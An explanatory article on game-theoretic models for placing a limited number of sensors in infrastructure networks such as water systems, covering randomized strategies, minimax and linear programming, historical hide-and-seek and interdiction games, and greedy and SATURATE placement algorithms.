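# Games for placing a limited number of sensors in a network whose components differ in criticality

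## The monitoring problem as a two-player game

A network monitoring game is a mathematical model of a contest between an operator, who has too few sensors to watch a whole network, and an attacker, who chooses a part of the network to damage and wants to avoid detection. Engineers and operations researchers use these games to plan the surveillance of water, gas and power systems. The parts of such a system are rarely equally important; a main that feeds a hospital, for example, matters more than a pipe at the end of a cul-de-sac. Both the operator and a competent attacker know these differences.

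The usual example is a water utility. *Strategic Monitoring of Networked Systems with Heterogeneous Security Levels* (Milošević, Dahan and colleagues, 2023) uses as a test case an anonymized Kentucky network that has 420 junctions, tanks and pumps, joined by 496 pipes, and supplies 2.28 million gallons a day. A utility like this can attach contaminant sensors to fire hydrants or valve access points, where they measure chlorine, turbidity and electrical conductivity, but it is unlikely to own hundreds of them. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Online Water Quality Monitoring in Distribution Systems* (2018) offers guidance for systems with anywhere from one monitoring station to numerous ones. *Network Inspection for Detecting Strategic Attacks* (Dahan, Sela and Amin, 2017) counts the wages of the employee who runs a detector as part of its cost, and notes that staff can move modern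 detectors from one site to another. The utility therefore has to decide repeatedly where to put its few sensors.

CBS News, in *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps* (August 2026), reported attacks on water systems in at least a dozen US states. *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* (Abdullahi, 2026) cites the federal cybersecurity agency CISA for its July total of over 100 systems. The intruders exploited industrial controllers, and a chlorine sensor is the wrong instrument for detecting that. The game applies to either kind of attack, provided the operator can say which sensor would detect what.

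### Components, monitoring sets and losses

*A Network Monitoring Game with Heterogeneous Component Criticality Levels* (Milošević, Dahan and colleagues, 2019) introduces the basic game with unequal components. The game has a list of components that an attacker could strike and a list of locations where the operator may put a sensor. In a water network, the components might be pipes and the locations junctions, or junctions might serve as both.

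Each location's monitoring set consists of the components whose attack a sensor there would detect. If the attack is contamination, a junction's monitoring set contains every point from which water flows past that junction. Direction of flow matters more than distance, so a sensor may detect a contaminant released a mile upstream but miss one released ten feet downstream.

The operator can place at most *b* sensors at one time, and *b* is the sensor budget. Each component *e* also has a criticality weight *w*(*e*), greater than 0 and no greater than 1, which is the loss to the operator if an attack on *e* goes undetected. The weight may stand for money, for people affected, for lost service or for some mixture of these. If the operator puts sensors at a set of locations *S* and the attacker strikes component *e*, the loss is

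L(*S*, *e*) = *w*(*e*) if no sensor in *S* monitors *e*,

L(*S*, *e*) = 0 if at least one sensor in *S* monitors *e*.

An example network in the 2023 paper by Milošević and colleagues has three sensor locations, X, Y and Z, and seven components. A sensor at X monitors components 1, 2 and 3, a sensor at Y monitors 3, 4 and 5, and a sensor at Z monitors 4, 6 and 7. Components 3 and 4 have weight 0.8, components 1, 5 and 7 have weight 0.5, and components 2 and 6 have weight 0.2. (The paper uses "security levels"; the weight is 1 minus the security level.) If the operator has two sensors and puts them at Y and Z, components 1 and 2 are unmonitored. The attacker's best choice is then to strike component 1, and the loss is 0.5.

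### The assumptions

Some of the model's simplifications favor the operator. The attacker cannot tamper with the sensors, although a real intruder might cut the power to a monitoring station. A sensor detects every attack within its monitoring set. Detection also prevents all harm, because the model assumes that an operator who knows of an attack can respond in time. This last assumption is optimistic for water networks. According to EPA, surveillance typically gives only a general indication that something may be wrong, and staff must then take samples to confirm or rule out particular contaminants. People may keep drinking the water in the meantime, so zero loss is the best case.

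Other assumptions are cautious. Both players know the network, the budget and the weights, and the game is zero-sum, so the attacker gains whatever the operator loses. Real attackers have their own aims. An extortionist, for example, may care little about how many households lose pressure, so *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets the two players value the same target differently. But an operator who plans for a well-informed and wholly hostile opponent obtains a bound on expected loss that also holds against attackers who know less or have different aims. The bound may not hold if the sensors or the response fail.

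The basic game also limits the attacker to one component at a time, and neither player sees the other's choice before making their own.

### One sensor and two components

The smallest instructive case has a pump of weight 1, a valve of weight 0.5 and a single sensor that can monitor only one of them. The losses are as follows.

| | Attack on the pump | Attack on the valve |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor at the pump | 0 | 0.5 |
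| Sensor at the valve | 1 | 0 |

With a fixed placement, the operator always plays the same row. The attacker's best response, the strategy that does best against a given strategy of the other player, is to strike the unmonitored component. The loss is 1 if the sensor is at the valve and 0.5 if it is at the pump, so the best fixed placement is at the pump.

No pair of fixed choices is stable here. If the sensor is at the pump, the attacker prefers to attack the valve. But if the attacker attacks the valve, the operator wants the sensor there, and then the attacker prefers the pump. Milošević and colleagues proved that a stable pair of fixed choices exists only when the operator has enough sensors to monitor every component at once. Lin and colleagues found the same cycle of responses in a related game with two attack routes and one perfect sensor.

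The operator can do better by randomizing. Let the sensor go to the pump with probability *p* and to the valve with probability 1 − *p*. An attack on the pump then costs 1 × (1 − *p*) on average, and an attack on the valve costs 0.5 × *p*. Raising *p* reduces the first cost and increases the second, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

1 − *p* = 0.5*p*, which gives *p* = 2/3.

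If the operator places the sensor at the pump two thirds of the time and at the valve one third of the time, the expected loss is 1/3 whichever component the attacker strikes. Randomizing therefore cuts the worst-case expected loss from 0.5 to 1/3 with no new equipment. This improvement depends on the probabilities, since an operator who tossed a fair coin would lose 0.5 on average to an attack on the pump, no better than with the fixed placement.

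The attacker can prevent the operator from reducing the expected loss below 1/3. Suppose the attacker strikes the pump with probability *q* and the valve otherwise. The expected loss is 0.5 × (1 − *q*) if the sensor is at the pump and *q* if it is at the valve. These are equal when *q* = 1/3, so at that value the expected loss is 1/3 wherever the operator puts the sensor. The attacker strikes the less valuable component two times in three because the operator guards the pump more heavily, and the attacker has to weigh the value of the target against the chance of detection.

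The sensor problem is the game Pick-a-Hand with the stakes halved. Karlin and Peres (2015) begin *Game Theory, Alive* with this game, in which one player hides either one coin in the left hand or two in the right, and the other picks a hand and wins whatever is in it. Leaving the valve unmonitored corresponds to hiding one coin, and leaving the pump unmonitored corresponds to hiding two. The value of Pick-a-Hand is 2/3, so the value of the sensor problem is 1/3. Milošević and colleagues derived a formula for any number of separately monitored components with any weights, and it also gives 1/3 here.

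### Equilibrium and game value

In a larger network, the operator randomizes over sets of locations. A randomized placement assigns a probability σ(*S*) to every set *S* of at most *b* locations. The operator might draw one set each day and send staff to install the sensors there. The placement probability of a location is the total probability of all the sets that contain it. If the operator always uses every sensor, the placement probabilities of all locations add up to *b*.

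The probability that each location holds a sensor is often enough to calculate the expected loss from an attack. When each component has only one location that can monitor it, the expected loss is the component's weight times the probability that the location is empty. When several locations can monitor the same component, the loss also depends on which locations are filled together. For example, suppose two locations can monitor a component, and each holds a sensor with probability 1/2. If the operator always fills exactly one of them, the component is never exposed, but if the operator fills both or neither with equal probability, it is exposed half the time.

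An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for each player, such that neither player can gain by changing only their own. In the example, the operator's probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 form an equilibrium with the attacker's probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. The expected loss at equilibrium is the game value *V*, the lowest expected loss that the operator can guarantee against any attack.

The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, guarantees that such a number exists. Without randomization, the two players can guarantee themselves different outcomes. An attacker who commits to a single known component gets nothing, since the operator will monitor it, while an operator who commits to a single known placement loses 0.5. If both may randomize, the attacker can guarantee an average gain of 1/3, and the operator can limit the average loss to the same amount. Von Neumann showed that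 the two guarantees match in this way in every zero-sum game with finitely many choices. All equilibria of a given game of this kind also have the same value, so the operator needs to find only one.

The guarantee does not depend on keeping the probabilities secret. In *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, von Stengel (2022) states that the other player may know the distribution but not the choice drawn from it. Randomizing gives no protection against an attacker who sees where the sensors are before striking.

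A more basic reservation about *V* is that it is an average. When both players follow their equilibrium strategies in the two-component game, the operator detects the attack with probability 4/9, loses 0.5 with probability 4/9 and loses 1 with probability 1/9. With the sensor fixed at the pump, the operator never loses more than 0.5. An operator who faces frequent small attacks should care about the average, but one who fears a single catastrophe might reasonably prefer the fixed placement, and the standard model cannot represent that preference.

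### The linear programs and their size

Finding an equilibrium is a problem in linear programming, the optimization of a linear quantity under linear constraints. The operator chooses the probabilities σ(*S*) and a number *z* so as to

minimize *z* subject to Σ σ(*S*) L(*S*, *e*) ≤ *z* for every component *e*,

where the sum runs over all placements *S* and the probabilities are non-negative and add up to 1. Each constraint caps the expected loss from an attack on one component, so *z* is the worst-case loss. The attacker chooses a probability τ(*e*) for each component and a number *y* so as to

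maximize *y* subject to Σ τ(*e*) L(*S*, *e*) ≥ *y* for every placement *S*,

where the sum runs over all components and the probabilities again add up to 1. For the pump and the valve, the operator's constraints are σ(valve) ≤ *z* and 0.5 σ(pump) ≤ *z*, which is the calculation already done by hand.

These two programs are duals of each other. Any *y* that the attacker can guarantee is at most any *z* that the operator can guarantee, and by the duality theorem of linear programming, the best *y* equals the best *z*. Von Stengel derives the minimax theorem from this fact in a few lines. The connection dates from the start of linear programming, when George Dantzig explained his new ideas to von Neumann in October 1947 and von Neumann responded with a lecture on duality.

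Linear programming therefore solves the problem in principle, but the number of possible placements makes the programs very large. With 200 locations there are 200 ways to place one sensor, 19,900 ways to place two and about 2.5 billion ways to place five. For a version of the game in which the operator places up to ten sensors and the attacker strikes up to ten of 200 components, Dahan and colleagues put the size of the linear programs at 2.37 × 10¹⁶ variables and constraints. If the attacker strikes only one component, the operator's program has just one loss constraint per component, but it still has a variable for each of the 2.37 × 10¹⁶ placements. A computer that listed a billion placements a second would need about nine months to list them all, before any optimization began. Requiring the operator to use all ten sensors hardly reduces the number of placements, since most of them already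 use all ten.

By a standard property of linear programs, some optimal solution gives positive probability to no more placements than there are components. An operator with 200 components therefore needs at most 200 of the 2.37 × 10¹⁶ possible placements, and the difficulty is finding them.

### Set covers and set packings

One can learn much about the value of the game, without solving it, from the network's set covers and set packings. A set cover is a set of locations whose sensors together monitor every component. An operator who has enough sensors for a set cover can install one and reduce the loss to zero. A set packing is a set of components chosen so that no single sensor can monitor two of them. It is useful to the attacker because each sensor can protect at most one component in it.

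In the seven-component network above, the only set cover consists of all three locations, because only X monitors component 1, only Y monitors component 5 and only Z monitors component 7. No location monitors more than one of these components, so they form a set packing. Components 3 and 5 do not, because a sensor at Y monitors both.

A packing can never be larger than a cover of the same network. Each component in the packing must have a sensor in the cover that monitors it, and no sensor can monitor two of these components, so the cover contains at least as many sensors as the packing has components. Dahan and colleagues reach the same conclusion through duality. If fractions of sensors and components are allowed, finding the smallest cover and finding the largest packing are dual linear programs with equal optimal values. Requiring whole numbers can only make the cover larger and the packing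 smaller.

The smallest cover and the largest packing can differ in size. Suppose there are three components and three locations, and each location monitors a different pair of components. One sensor always leaves a component unmonitored, so the smallest cover has two locations. Any two components are monitored by a common location, so the largest packing has only one component. If fractional covers and packings were allowed, both sizes would be 1.5.

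When the sizes do agree, they can be enough to solve a game. In the example with seven components, if the operator has two sensors, every fixed placement leaves one of components 1, 5 and 7 unmonitored and so loses 0.5. If the operator instead leaves out X, Y or Z with probability 1/3 each, an attack on component 1, 5 or 7 causes an expected loss of 0.5 × 1/3 = 1/6, and an attack on component 2 or 6 causes a smaller one. An attack on component 3 or 4, the most critical components, causes no loss, because two locations monitor each of them and at least one of the two always has a sensor. The attacker can strike components 1, 5 and 7 with equal probability. Two sensors can protect only two of the three, so the expected loss is at least 1/6 whatever the operator does, and the value of the game is exactly 1/6.

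## Early games about hiding, guarding and interdiction, 1950s to 1990s

The earliest precursor of the network monitoring game is a hide-and-seek game that John von Neumann published in 1953. The hider picks one cell of an *n* × *n* matrix, and the seeker, without knowing the cell, picks an entire row or column. *Strategic Network Inspection with Location-Specific Detection Capabilities* (Bahamondes and Dahan, 2024) translates this into sensor terms. The cells are the components, the rows and columns are the sensor locations, and each location's monitoring set consists of the cells in that row or column. The seeker is an operator with one sensor, which can monitor any given component from exactly two locations.

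Each cell (*i*, *j*) has a positive number μ(*i*, *j*). If the seeker's row or column contains the hider's cell, the hider pays the seeker 1/μ(*i*, *j*). Otherwise, nobody pays. These are the payoffs in Dantzig (1952), *Comments on J. von Neumann's "The Problem of Optimal Assignment"*, and in Adler, Bullinger and Vazirani (2024), *A Generalization of von Neumann's Reduction from the Assignment Problem*. Bahamondes and Dahan describe the seeker as paying the hider after a miss, but von Neumann's main result depends on there being no payment after a miss.

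### Hiding places and job assignments

That result connects the game to the optimal assignment problem, in which a manager assigns *n* workers to *n* jobs, one worker per job, to maximize total output. Worker *i* produces μ(*i*, *j*) in job *j*. Von Neumann showed that the hider's best strategies correspond to the best assignments, and the value of the game is 1 divided by the largest possible total output.

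The reciprocals make the two problems match. Suppose the hider uses cell (*i*, *j*) with probability *q*(*i*, *j*), and the expected payment is at most *v* whichever row or column the seeker picks. For each row *i* this means

Σ *q*(*i*, *j*)/μ(*i*, *j*) ≤ *v*,

where the sum runs over the columns, and a similar inequality holds for each column. Now let *x*(*i*, *j*) = *q*(*i*, *j*)/(*v* μ(*i*, *j*)). In every row and every column, these new numbers add up to at most 1, so *x*(*i*, *j*) can stand for the share of worker *i*'s time that goes to job *j*. Total output is the sum of μ(*i*, *j*) *x*(*i*, *j*) over all cells. The μ's cancel, leaving the sum of the *q*'s divided by *v*, which is 1/*v*. The steps also work in reverse, so the hider minimizes *v* by finding the time-sharing plan with the largest output.

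A manager may not want to split workers between jobs, and Dantzig gave a short proof that splitting never helps. A linear program of this kind has an optimal solution at a corner of the set of allowed solutions. At a corner, at most 2*n* − 1 of the *x*'s are positive, because only 2*n* − 1 of the 2*n* row and column equations are independent. Some row must therefore contain exactly one positive entry, since two or more in every row would make at least 2*n*. That entry must be 1, and deleting its row and column leaves a smaller problem of the same type. Repeating the argument shows that every worker has one whole job.

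A case with two workers and two jobs shows how the hider and seeker behave.

| Output μ | Job 1 | Job 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Worker 2 | 3 | 1 |

One assignment produces 5 + 1 = 6 and the other produces 4 + 3 = 7, so the value of the game is 1/7. The hider uses the two cells of the better assignment in proportion to their outputs, choosing the 4 with probability 4/7 and the 3 with probability 3/7. Each row and each column contains one of these cells, so the expected payment is 4/7 × 1/4 = 1/7 or 3/7 × 1/3 = 1/7, whichever row or column the seeker chooses. The seeker can guarantee the same amount by choosing the first row with probability 4/7, the first column with probability 2/7 and the second row with probability 1/7.

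The hider never uses the cell with output 5, even though a hider found there loses only 1/5, the smallest loss in the matrix. The seeker's strategy covers that cell with probability 6/7, so a hider there would lose 6/35 on average, slightly more than 1/7.

The game is also much smaller than a list of all possible assignments. With 20 workers and 20 jobs, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ assignments, but in the corresponding game the hider has 400 choices and the seeker has 40. Adler and colleagues discuss evidence that von Neumann already understood the difference between problems a computer can solve in a reasonable time and those it cannot.

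Karlin and Peres describe a simpler version in which a robber hides in a safehouse at some intersection of a street and an avenue, and a cop travels along one road. The cop wins 1 for finding the robber and 0 otherwise. The cop should choose at random from a smallest set of roads that passes every safehouse, and the robber should choose at random from a largest set of safehouses, no two of which share a road. In sensor terms, these are a smallest set cover and a largest set packing. Dénes Kőnig proved that the two always have the same size in a grid. If that size is *k*, the cop finds the robber with probability 1/*k*, so an operator with one sensor and components of weight 1 would face an expected loss of 1 − 1/*k*.

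However, von Neumann's numbers set how much the hider loses when found, rather than the loss from a missed attack, so they are not criticality weights.

### Guarding targets of unequal value

Games about targets of different value came from military planning, much of it at the RAND Corporation. Belzer, Dresher and Helmer-Hirschberg (1949), in *Local Defense of Targets of Equal Value*, assumed that each side knew the other's strength but not where the other would use it. Dantzig (1952), in *Algorithm for computing optimum distribution of local defense*, assumed, more pessimistically, that the attacker discovers where the defenses are. Dresher, a RAND mathematician, later introduced game theory and its military and economic uses in *Games of Strategy* (1961).

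Dresher is also the source of the "no soft spot" principle, under which the defender should leave no target where an attack would do more damage than at the guarded targets. This does not require guarding every target. *An attack‐defense game with matrix strategies* (Cohen, 1966) applied the principle to players with several types of weapon.

Suppose an attacker has five units, a defender has five guards, and there are three targets worth 3, 2 and 1. Each guard stops one attacking unit at its own target, and each unit that gets through does damage equal to the target's value. The defender should put three guards at the first target, two at the second and none at the third. Sending all five units to the first target then does 3 × 2 = 6 damage, and sending them to the second does 2 × 3 = 6. The third target is unguarded, but sending all five units there does only 5 damage. Moving a guard to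 it would protect the least attractive target and expose a more attractive one. The least critical components are left unmonitored in the sensor games of 2019 for similar reasons.

The attacker can guarantee an average damage of 6 by sending everything to the first target with probability 2/5 and to the second with probability 3/5. Allocating three, two and zero guards limits the damage to 6 even if the attacker knows the allocation. The defender therefore does not need to randomize and gains nothing from secrecy.

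It helps a great deal with sensors. Each additional guard would stop another unit of an attack, but a perfect sensor detects an attack of any size, so a second one covering the same component adds nothing. A guard also protects only the target where it stands. The defender in the example can make the two main targets equally unattractive by dividing the guards between them, but the operator with one sensor for a pump and a valve could do this only on average.

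The Colonel Blotto games, another family of military games, are closer to sensing in one respect, because the payoff can jump when one side outnumbers the other. In *Systems Defense Games*, Shubik and Weber trace the first example to Émile Borel, who considered two equal forces and three points. If the attacker wins each point where it sends more troops than the defender has, no fixed defense is safe, because the attacker can ignore the strongest point and outnumber the defender at the other two.

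### Inspecting a route

Washburn and Wood (1995), in *Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction*, set the game on a network. An evader chooses a path between two points, and an inspector sets up a checkpoint on one arc, a direct link between neighboring points. If the evader uses that arc, the inspector detects the evader with a known probability, which can differ from arc to arc. The evader tries to minimize the overall chance of detection, and the inspector tries to maximize it. Washburn and Wood had in mind US and allied forces trying to stop drugs and precursor chemicals on the rivers, roads and air routes of Latin America and the Caribbean.

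A journey with 20 stages and a choice of two roads at each stage has only 40 arcs but over a million paths. Washburn and Wood avoided listing the paths by turning the game into a network-flow problem.

Let *f*(*a*) be the probability that the evader uses arc *a*, and let *p*(*a*) be the probability that an inspector on that arc detects an evader who uses it. The *f*(*a*) form a flow of one unit from the start to the destination, since an evader who enters an intermediate point must also leave it. A checkpoint on arc *a* detects the evader with probability *p*(*a*) *f*(*a*). To keep this at or below *v* on every arc, the evader needs *f*(*a*) ≤ *v*/*p*(*a*). Dividing the flow by *v* gives a flow of 1/*v* units through a network in which arc *a* has capacity 1/*p*(*a*). The smallest *v* therefore corresponds to the largest flow, *F*, through this network, and the probability of detection at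 equilibrium is 1/*F*. Reciprocals appear for much the same reason as in von Neumann's game.

The inspector's strategy uses a smallest cut of the same network. A cut is a set of arcs that every path must cross at least once, and the smallest total capacity of any cut equals the largest flow, *F*. The inspector chooses each arc *a* in a smallest cut with probability (1/*p*(*a*))/*F*, so the chance of detection on each is 1/*F*.

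Suppose a smuggler can reach a port by road or by river and must then pass through the port gate. A checkpoint detects the smuggler with probability 1/2 on the road, 1/4 on the river and 1/8 at the crowded gate. The capacities are therefore 2, 4 and 8. The road and river together can carry 6 units and the gate 8, so the largest flow is 6 and the smuggler faces a 1/6 chance of detection. The inspector should watch the road one third of the time and the river two thirds of the time, and the smuggler should use them in the same proportions. The river needs more of the inspector's time because inspections there are less effective, so equal attention would make it the safer route for the smuggler.

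The inspector never inspects the gate, although every path goes through it. A permanent checkpoint there would detect the smuggler with probability only 1/8. If better equipment raised that probability above 1/6, the inspector should always inspect the gate.

Baïou and Barahona (2016), in *Network Disconnection Games*, solved a companion problem in which the attacker chooses a cut to block every path and the inspector again checks one arc. The solution uses a shortest path instead of a largest flow. If each arc has length 1/*p*(*a*), the inspector should pick an arc from a shortest path with probability proportional to its length.

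### How much randomizing can gain

Neither paper measures how badly an inspector would do with a fixed plan. *On the power of randomization in network interdiction* (Bertsimas, Nasrabadi and Orlin, 2013) does this for a related game, in which a flow player tries to send as much material as possible through a network of arcs with limited capacity and an interdictor removes Γ arcs. The flow player sees which arcs are missing before sending anything if the interdictor makes a fixed choice, but knows only the probabilities and must plan the flow in advance if the interdictor randomizes.

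Bertsimas and colleagues proved that the best fixed choice lets through at most Γ + 1 times as much material as the best randomized one. An example based on theirs comes close to this limit. A hundred arcs of capacity 1 lead from the source to a hub, five arcs of unlimited capacity lead from the hub to the destination, and the interdictor can remove four arcs (Γ = 4). The best fixed choice is to remove four narrow arcs, which leaves a flow of 96. Removing four fixed wide arcs would achieve nothing, because the flow player would send everything along the fifth. But if the interdictor picks the four wide arcs at random, the flow player must divide the material among all five without knowing which will survive, and 20 units get through on average. The ratio is 4.8, and it approaches 5 as the number of narrow arcs grows.

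In the proof, the flow player sends at most θ units along any arc. Removing Γ arcs then destroys at most Γθ units, so a total flow of *F* always delivers at least *F* − Γθ. With the best choice of θ, this guaranteed delivery is at least 1/(Γ + 1) of what gets through against the best fixed removal. A randomizing interdictor cannot reduce the flow below this guarantee, so randomizing lowers the flow by at most a factor of Γ + 1.

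The limit does not carry over to sensors. For example, suppose a network has ten components of weight 1 and ten sensor locations, and each location monitors all the components except a different one. A single fixed sensor leaves one component exposed, so the loss is 1. Moving the sensor at random among the locations leaves each component exposed only one time in ten, which reduces the expected loss to 0.1. This is a tenfold gain, whereas a formula of "sensors plus one" would allow only a twofold gain.

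### One inspector or many

The early games collectively contain most of the parts of the monitoring problem, but no single game combines them. The RAND defenders had many guards, but each guard protected only one target. A single choice by von Neumann's seeker or Washburn and Wood's inspector could cover many of the opponent's options, and different choices could cover the same option. In the basic games, however, the seeker chose only one row or column at a time, and the inspector only one arc. Washburn and Wood extended their methods to several interdictors, but still for evaders on paths rather than for sensors with arbitrary monitoring sets.

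The calculation is much easier with only one inspector. The chance that von Neumann's seeker covers a cell is the probability of choosing its row plus the probability of choosing its column, because the seeker never chooses both. With two seekers, this sum no longer gives the chance of coverage, because one might choose the row while the other chooses the column, so the operator has to consider whole sets of locations. Bertsimas and colleagues found a similar difficulty in interdiction. They could efficiently compute the best randomized strategy when the interdictor removed one arc, but proved the problem strongly NP-hard for an arbitrary number of arcs, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP.

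## Placing sensors in water networks, 2001 to 2011

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, water engineers took up the problem of placing many sensors at once, which the early games had mostly left aside. Ostfeld, Uber and colleagues (2008), in *The Battle of the Water Sensor Networks (BWSN)*, call deliberate contamination the hardest threat to a water system to address, because nobody knows in advance what an intruder will inject, where, or when. Sensors were also expensive, at about $14,000 each according to Krause (2012), in *Submodular Optimization in Computational Sustainability*.

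Water networks also suited this work because researchers could simulate attacks on them. EPANET, a free program from the US Environmental Protection Agency, calculates how a contaminant spreads through a given set of pipes, so they could test a sensor placement against thousands of simulated poisonings on a desktop computer.

### The Battle of the Water Sensor Networks

By 2006 there were many placement methods but little evidence about which worked best, so the organizers of a symposium in Cincinnati that August held a competition. Fifteen groups of researchers and practicing engineers entered. Each group placed 5 sensors and then 20 in each of two real networks, altered to hide their identities. The smaller network had 126 nodes and 168 pipes, and the larger had 12,523 nodes and 14,822 pipes.

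In the base case, an intruder injects about 57 kilograms of contaminant over two hours, at a random node and time. A sensor detects any trace instantly, and all exposure then stops. The other cases have a ten-hour injection, a three-hour delay before the utility responds, or two injections at once. The organizers scored each design on the average detection time, number of people affected and volume of contaminated water consumed, and on the share of events detected.

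The first three averages left out every event the sensors missed, which produced odd results. Trachtman, a consulting engineer, chose sites by common-sense criteria such as population, flow patterns and critical customers. Dorini and colleagues used a randomized search algorithm. With five sensors in the smaller network, the two designs scored as follows.

| Design | Average time to detection | People affected | Share of events detected |
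|---|---|---|---|
| Trachtman | 391 minutes | 142 | 24% |
| Dorini and colleagues | 1,068 minutes | 258 | 80% |

Trachtman's sensors had the shortest detection time of any entry but missed three quarters of the events. Ostfeld and colleagues justified the rule on the grounds that many injections at the edge of a network spread very little and never reach a sensor. If each of these counted as a very long detection time, the best designs would put sensors at the edges to catch them. They conceded that this reasoning does not apply to the number of people affected, since an injection that hardly spreads harms few people however long it lasts. One team, led by Andreas Krause, objected during the competition that the missed events might be the critical ones.

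The organizers declared no winner, because a design could nearly always gain on one criterion by giving up another. Instead, they counted nondominated designs, those that no other entry beat on both the detection rate and one of the other three criteria. With three such comparisons in each of ten cases, a team could score at most 30. Krause's team scored 26, and the runner-up, led by Jonathan Berry, scored 21. Krause later described this as performing 24% better than the runner-up, but Ostfeld and colleagues did not claim that their way of comparing designs was better than others. For five sensors in the larger network, the two teams chose the same locations by different methods.

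In the larger network, the highest detection rate any entry achieved with 20 sensors was 42%. A typical injection contaminated only about 2% of the network, so most sensors were far from it.

### Diminishing returns and the greedy algorithm

Krause's team relied on the fact that each additional sensor tends to help less than the one before. The seven-component network described earlier has this property. A sensor at Y monitors components 3, 4 and 5, so if it is the only sensor, it adds three components to those monitored. If a sensor at X already monitors component 3, the sensor at Y adds only two. If there is also a sensor at Z, which monitors components 4, 6 and 7, the sensor at Y adds only component 5.

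Mathematicians call this property submodularity. Let *F*(*A*) be the benefit of a set of sensors *A*. The function *F* is submodular if, whenever *B* contains all the sensors in *A* and possibly more, a new sensor *s* satisfies

*F*(*A* ∪ {*s*}) − *F*(*A*) ≥ *F*(*B* ∪ {*s*}) − *F*(*B*).

Krause, Leskovec and colleagues (2008), in *Efficient Sensor Placement Optimization for Securing Large Water Distribution Networks*, proved that a large class of realistic criteria is submodular, including reductions in detection time and in the number of people affected. For any one contamination event, only the first sensor to detect it matters. A new sensor therefore helps by the time it saves over the current earliest detection, and that saving never grows as the operator adds other sensors. Averaging over many events preserves submodularity.

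Finding the best set of sensors is still NP-hard, but a simple greedy algorithm comes close. It starts with no sensors and repeatedly adds the one that increases *F* the most. Suppose the operator of the seven-component network has two sensors and every component is equally likely to be attacked. Each of the three locations monitors three components, so the algorithm might choose Y first. It then adds X or Z, and the two sensors monitor five components, while the best pair, X and Z, monitors six.

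In 1978, Nemhauser and colleagues proved that the greedy algorithm achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the best possible benefit, or about 63%, if *F* is submodular and extra sensors never do harm. To see why, let *F*\* be the benefit of the best *b* sensors. At any stage, adding all *b* of them to the current set would raise the benefit to at least *F*\*. Because of diminishing returns, at least one of them would close at least 1/*b* of the remaining gap on its own, and the greedy choice does at least as well. Each step therefore leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/*b* of the gap, and after *b* steps the gap is at most (1 − 1/*b*)^*b* times *F*\*, which is less than *F*\*/e. According to Krause, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more in general unless P = NP.

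The 63% guarantee is for the worst case over all possible networks, and an operator can usually get a better guarantee for a particular one. The operator starts with a finished placement of *b* sensors and calculates how much benefit each unused location would add to it. Because of diminishing returns, the benefit of the best placement of *b* sensors cannot exceed the current benefit plus the *b* largest of these gains. This check works however the placement was chosen, including by an engineer's judgment.

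### Results on large networks

Using this check, Krause, Leskovec and colleagues found that their placements usually achieved at least 95% of the best possible score. They tested the method on the two competition networks and on a real drinking water system with more than 21,000 nodes, whereas most earlier methods worked only on networks of up to about 500 nodes.

For the larger competition network, they simulated all 3.6 million events the rules allowed, one injection at each node at each of 288 times of day. The simulations took two weeks on 40 processors and produced 152 gigabytes of data. The rival integer-programming approach of Berry's team was limited to four times of day per node.

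With so many events, the greedy algorithm took 30 hours to place 20 sensors, because it recalculated the gain from every location at every step. Diminishing returns make most of this work unnecessary, since a location's gain in an earlier step is an upper limit on its gain now. The algorithm can keep the locations in order of their old gains and recalculate the gain of only the top one. If that location stays at the top, it is the best choice. This shortcut, which Minoux published in 1978, cut the time for 20 sensors to one hour.

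These results concern events chosen at random, so they are good evidence that greedy placement works against accidents or against an intruder who picks a hydrant without much thought.

### When the attacker chooses

A sensor placement that minimizes the average loss can still perform badly against an attacker who chooses the target. Suppose an operator has one sensor, which can monitor either a hospital main of weight 1 or ten side streets of weight 0.2 each. If all 11 components are equally likely to be attacked, the expected loss is 10/11 × 0.2, or 0.18, with the sensor at the main, and 1/11 × 1, or 0.09, with the sensor at the streets. Monitoring the streets is therefore better on average, but an attacker who knows the sensor is there will strike the main and cause a loss of 1. With the sensor at the main, the worst loss is 0.2.

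The competition's criteria partly accounted for unequal harm by counting the people affected, but they gave every injection site the same probability. An attacker with a copy of EPANET could run the same simulations as the utility and choose an event that the sensors miss.

The worst-case problem is to choose *b* fixed locations that maximize the lowest score over all possible attacks. An attack's score can be 1 minus the loss it causes, so higher scores are better for the operator.

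The greedy algorithm can fail badly here. Suppose there are two possible attacks and the operator has two sensors. A sensor at location P detects attack 1 immediately, for a score of 1, but never detects attack 2, for a score of 0. Location Q does the reverse. Location R detects both attacks, but so late that each scores only 0.1. A single sensor at P or Q has a lowest score of 0, so the greedy algorithm starts with R. No second sensor can then raise the lowest score above 0.1, but sensors at P and Q would have achieved 1. The lowest score is not submodular, because adding Q raises it by 0 when there are no other sensors and by 1 when there is already a sensor at P.

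No other efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed positive fraction of the best worst-case score either, unless P = NP. If every component has weight 1, the worst-case score is 1 when the sensors form a set cover and 0 otherwise. An algorithm with such a guarantee would therefore have to find a set cover of *b* sensors whenever one existed, which is NP-hard.

### The SATURATE algorithm

Krause, McMahan and colleagues (2008), in *Robust Submodular Observation Selection*, got around this obstacle by allowing the algorithm to use more than *b* sensors. Their method, SATURATE, works by setting a target score *c* and testing whether it is achievable:

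1. Choose *c* halfway between the highest score known to be achievable and the lowest known to be out of reach.
2. Cap the score of every attack at *c*, and average the capped scores. The average equals *c* only if every attack scores at least *c*.
3. Add sensors greedily until the average reaches *c*.
4. If this takes more than α*b* sensors, where α is a number explained below, lower the target. Otherwise keep the placement and raise the target.
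5. Repeat until the range of possible targets is very small.

Improving protection against an attack that already meets the target does not raise the capped average, so the algorithm improves protection against attacks that still fall short. A submodular score remains submodular when capped at a fixed level, so the capped average has diminishing returns and the greedy algorithm works well on it.

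In the example with P, Q and R, the search starts with a target of 0.5. A sensor at P or Q raises the capped average to 0.25, while one at R raises it only to 0.1. The algorithm picks P and then Q, which together raise the average to 0.5. The same two sensors meet every higher target up to 1, so SATURATE finds the placement that the simple greedy method missed.

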